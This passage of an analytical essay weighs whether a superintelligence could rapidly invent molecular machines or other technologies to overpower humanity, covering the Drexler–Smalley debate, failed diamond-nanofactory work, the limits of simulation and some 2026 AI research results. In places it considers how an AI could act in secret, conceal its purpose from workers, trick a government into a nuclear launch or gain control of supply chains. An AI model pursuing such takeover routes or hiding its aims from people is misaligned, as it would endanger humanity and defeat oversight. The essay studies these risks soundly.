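The idea of such machines comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed "molecular assemblers" in a 1986 book and analysed possible designs in *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists normally mix reactive molecules and let them collide at random, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to making Lego models by shaking a bag of bricks. In Drexler's method, mechanosynthesis, a tiny device would instead hold a reactive molecule and press it against the exact spot where it should bond. Such devices could be very productive, because a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its movement about a million times as often.

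Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought that molecular assemblers were physically impossible. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced an exchange of letters between Smalley and Drexler. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need several fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, but that the fingers would themselves be made of atoms and would not fit into so small a space (the "fat fingers" problem). He had also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers (the "sticky fingers" problem).

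Drexler replied that no assembler design had such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes build precise structures without controlling every atom separately, because the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to one another. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but argued that enzymes work only in water and so cannot make steel, copper or crystals of silicon. He said a machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries.

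Drexler answered that the factories would contain no enzymes. They would work more like ordinary factories, with conveyors that brought molecules together and kept them away from anything else they might react with. Smalley was unconvinced, because pushing two molecules together usually produces a reaction, but rarely the desired one. He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

Smalley's claim about water was too strong, since chemists routinely run controlled reactions in other liquids. Drexler wrote in 2004 that no scientist had been willing to endorse it, according to *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* from the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded. The objection about the short list is harder to answer, because nobody can find out how long the list is without trying the reactions.

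### Ten months with diamond

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal, traces the history of the Nanofactory Collaboration, which set out in the early 2000s to build Drexler's machines from diamond-like materials. The group hoped to sell working nanofactories by 2030.

Their first task was to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool can't grip atoms by friction at that scale, so it has to bond to them and then let go. Titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one and then ripping your hand away. In one simulation, the better of two tools failed to leave the atoms behind in four out of five attempts. In a later, more advanced simulation, the same tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The simulations also suggested that two of these tools would fuse if they touched.

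Only one team in the collaboration did experiments. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham started in 2008, and after ten months had only a few poor images of the diamond surface. They needed good images to check whether they had placed an atom correctly. They switched to silicon and used mechanical force to operate a tiny switch, which is far simpler than a factory. Titotal guessed that at the 2023 rate of research such factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all.

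The failure of one small, underfunded project is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do. The reason it failed is more informative. The theorists had spent years calculating which tool would work best, but the experimenters could not see the surface well enough to use any of the tools.

In the discussion below the post, titotal put the chance that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria is physically possible at above 95%, but the chance for one made of diamond at no more than 10%. Another participant guessed that a million superintelligences would have about a 50% chance of inventing powerful self-copying machines within a few years. Titotal did not think the superintelligences could do so in one year with the resources available on Earth. By then, the two participants disagreed mainly about how long the experiments would take.

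### Whether invention needs experiments

*Contra EY* (2022), a post on LessWrong named after Yudkowsky's initials, extends the objection to any new technology:

1. Machines like Yudkowsky's would be a new kind of invention, not an improvement on an old one.
2. New kinds of invention take people decades of trial and error.
3. An AI would depend on people to carry out its experiments until it had capable robots.
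4. Thinking and simulation cannot replace the experiments.
5. An AI would therefore need at least 30 years before it could manage without people.

The post's evidence comes from the history of technology. Moderna made the first batch of its COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but 36 years after researchers first made the type of molecule the vaccine uses. The post also gives 27 years as the time from the Wright brothers' first work to mass-produced aircraft. That figure is too high, because factories built well over 100,000 aircraft during the First World War, which ended 15 years after the first powered flight.

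A bigger problem is that people spent many of the years in these intervals thinking, raising money or working on something else rather than running experiments. A faster mind would save some of that time, but not the time spent waiting for physical results. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the trip takes 72 minutes.

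The same arithmetic applies to an invention that would take people 30 years. The table is for a hypothetical AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as people.

| Share of the 30 years spent on physical work | Time needed if physical work takes as long as before | Time needed if physical work is also 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 15 years | 18 months |
| A tenth | 3 years | 4 months |
| A hundredth | 4 months | 3 weeks |

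Nobody has measured these shares for molecular machines, so "30 years" and "a few months" are both guesses. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that researchers have studied how capable AI might become but have hardly ever estimated how long it would take to develop a particular technology.

### Ways to need fewer experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would delay a superintelligence, but expect it to avoid much of the delay, partly by getting more out of existing data. General relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades earlier, so a careful physicist could have accepted the theory without waiting for the eclipse test of 1919. Einstein also published a wrong figure for the bending of starlight in 1911 and corrected it through further thought before anyone had measured the effect. But Reed (2026)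 argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that in many fields the necessary data do not exist and simulation cannot supply them.

Simulation is the second way to avoid experiments, and its limits are partly mathematical. An exact description of 50 quantum particles that can each be in two states takes about 10¹⁵ numbers, and each extra particle doubles that. One of Drexler's gears has about 3,500 atoms. Physicists use approximations instead, but titotal notes that good ones can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer. A reader of *Contra EY* replied that an engineer does not need exact answers. An AI that knew the strength of a bond only to within 5% could apply 10% more force than it expected to need, and it could choose designs whose behaviour was easy to predict. This is a good reply for known sources of error, but it would not have helped the diamond project, whose simulations could not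 have revealed that the surface was so hard to see.

An AI could also run many experiments at once, but not when each one depends on the result of the last. *Contra EY* quotes an estimate that a computer chip takes 14 to 24 weeks to get from raw materials to finished product. If a new device needed ten successive versions, each with its own chip, making the chips alone would take roughly three to five years. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the Human Genome Project as an example of clever people removing such delays, but the project finished only two years early on a fifteen-year plan.

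Running more experiments also takes more labor. Titotal argues that an AI working in secret could either employ people, who work at human speed, or have an automated laboratory built, which would take people years. Robotic laboratories like the one GPT-5 used already weaken this argument for some work in biology. They would be less useful for molecular machines, which need instruments that no such laboratory is known to have. An AI that ran thousands of experiments to save time would also have to hide its purpose from many more people.

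An AI would not need new science to cause destruction with weapons that already exist. *Contra EY* acknowledges that tricking a government into a nuclear launch requires no invention, but replies that people could do this without AI, so AI would only "somewhat increase" the risk. This reply is weak because very few people want to start a nuclear war, and an AI that wanted to would add to their number. The post also predicts that an AI would eventually replace people, after decades of persuading them to let it run their supply chains. Its argument is about how much time people would have before then, and it recommends using that time to manage AI's access to the physical world more carefully.

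### Evidence from 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case where thinking is enough. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down when a smoothly varying outside force acts on the fluid. This settled part of a 90-year-old problem. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* reports that thousands of agents worked on it for about 88 hours. A computer can check a proof line by line, so nobody had to run experiments on a fluid. The result makes it hard to argue that AI lacks the reasoning ability to invent new technology. It is much weaker evidence that AI could skip experiments, because engineers have known these equations since the nineteenth century and still test designs in wind tunnels.

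A biology project in the same month went differently. Anthropic asked Claude to search DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, and one noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. The pattern somewhat resembled the one in CRISPR, the system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic said such an analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks or months, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News. Human researchers then confirmed in a laboratory that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does or whether it can edit genes.

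The search shows how much an AI can find in data that people have already collected, but those data were not enough to establish function. A delay of a few weeks means little, since biologists noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987 and did not demonstrate their function until 2007. If AI shortens that gap to a few months, the argument from trial and error will look much weaker.

The novelty of the finding is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work there, some of which he had shared with Claude. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used his work, and says Anthropic denies training the model on users' conversations. Anthropic also acknowledges that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and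 claims only to have recognised the pattern beside it. If Claude did draw on Mestre's work, the case would be weaker evidence of what AI can discover by itself, though the function would be just as unknown.

A third result, from August, lies between these two. Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Specialists have usually taken months per target to design one from scratch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, whereas Claude worked on its own in 48-hour sessions. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* explains that Claude coordinated existing design programs, which people had developed using decades of laboratory measurements. Some of the designs then worked in laboratory tests.

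This supports Yudkowsky and Soares more than the enzyme does, because the AI designed new physical objects that worked without a long series of failures. But binders are well studied, and a binder only has to attach to its target. Adaptyv Bio, a biotechnology company that published a case study of the designs, rated Claude as at least expert-level at using protein design tools but far from able to cure diseases by itself. A self-copying machine would need thousands of parts to work together, and no comparable store of data exists for such machines.

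### Routes that nobody has listed

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a superintelligence would defeat humanity even without molecular machines. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* they call the exact technologies hard to predict, but they are more confident that a superintelligence's technology would come close to the limits of what physics allows. The Existential Risk Observatory appealed to the same idea when it objected to RAND's three channels.

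There is good historical reason to expect new dangerous technologies. A scientist in 1850 could not have listed the weapons of 1950. The people who invented those weapons were no cleverer than the people of 1850, but they had more knowledge and better tools. Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that a deeper understanding of the world keeps producing more power both to improve it and to damage it. A superintelligence would add to that understanding and be better at using it. Earlier lists of possible dangers were incomplete, and the list people had drawn up by 2026 probably is too. For this reason, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes technologies "we haven't yet concretely anticipated" among the dangers of rapid progress in AI.

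One objection is that no evidence could refute the claim. If a critic shows that one route would fail, its defenders can always say that a superintelligence would choose another route. Readers of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* on LessWrong debated this using the example of a passenger who insists that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, the passenger predicts that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The passenger may be right, but other people should now be a little less worried. Another reader answered that the real fear was of a saboteur on board, and that the boilers were only one example of what a saboteur might do.

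Both readers have a point, as a calculation shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI could find a decisive new technology. Suppose also that any proposed example would prove unworkable 60% of the time if an AI could find such a technology, and 90% of the time if it could not. One failed example then lowers the 50% to 40%, and ten independent failures lower it to under 2%. These figures are invented, but anyone whose estimate would not change at all after ten failures is no longer basing it on evidence.

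History also supports a weaker conclusion than the one Yudkowsky and Soares draw. It gives good reason to expect that there are dangerous technologies nobody has listed, but much less reason to expect that an AI could build one quickly and in secret, because the surprising inventions of the past usually took years of work that other people could see. As titotal points out, for every idea that changed the world, many others proved unworkable or too expensive.

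Epoch AI proposes a way to make the disagreement testable. Researchers would choose one technology, state how many AIs there are, how fast they work and what equipment they can use, and then estimate how long development would take. They would not need to know what a superintelligence would be like, because if a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build the technology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Similar studies have sometimes worked. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose its examples from the successes.

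The argument that AI could find routes to destruction that no one has listed will become much more convincing if AI systems begin to produce working physical inventions after two or three rounds of experiments, in fields where people needed hundreds. If AI systems still need about as many rounds as people do, people will have more time to notice what an AI is building.
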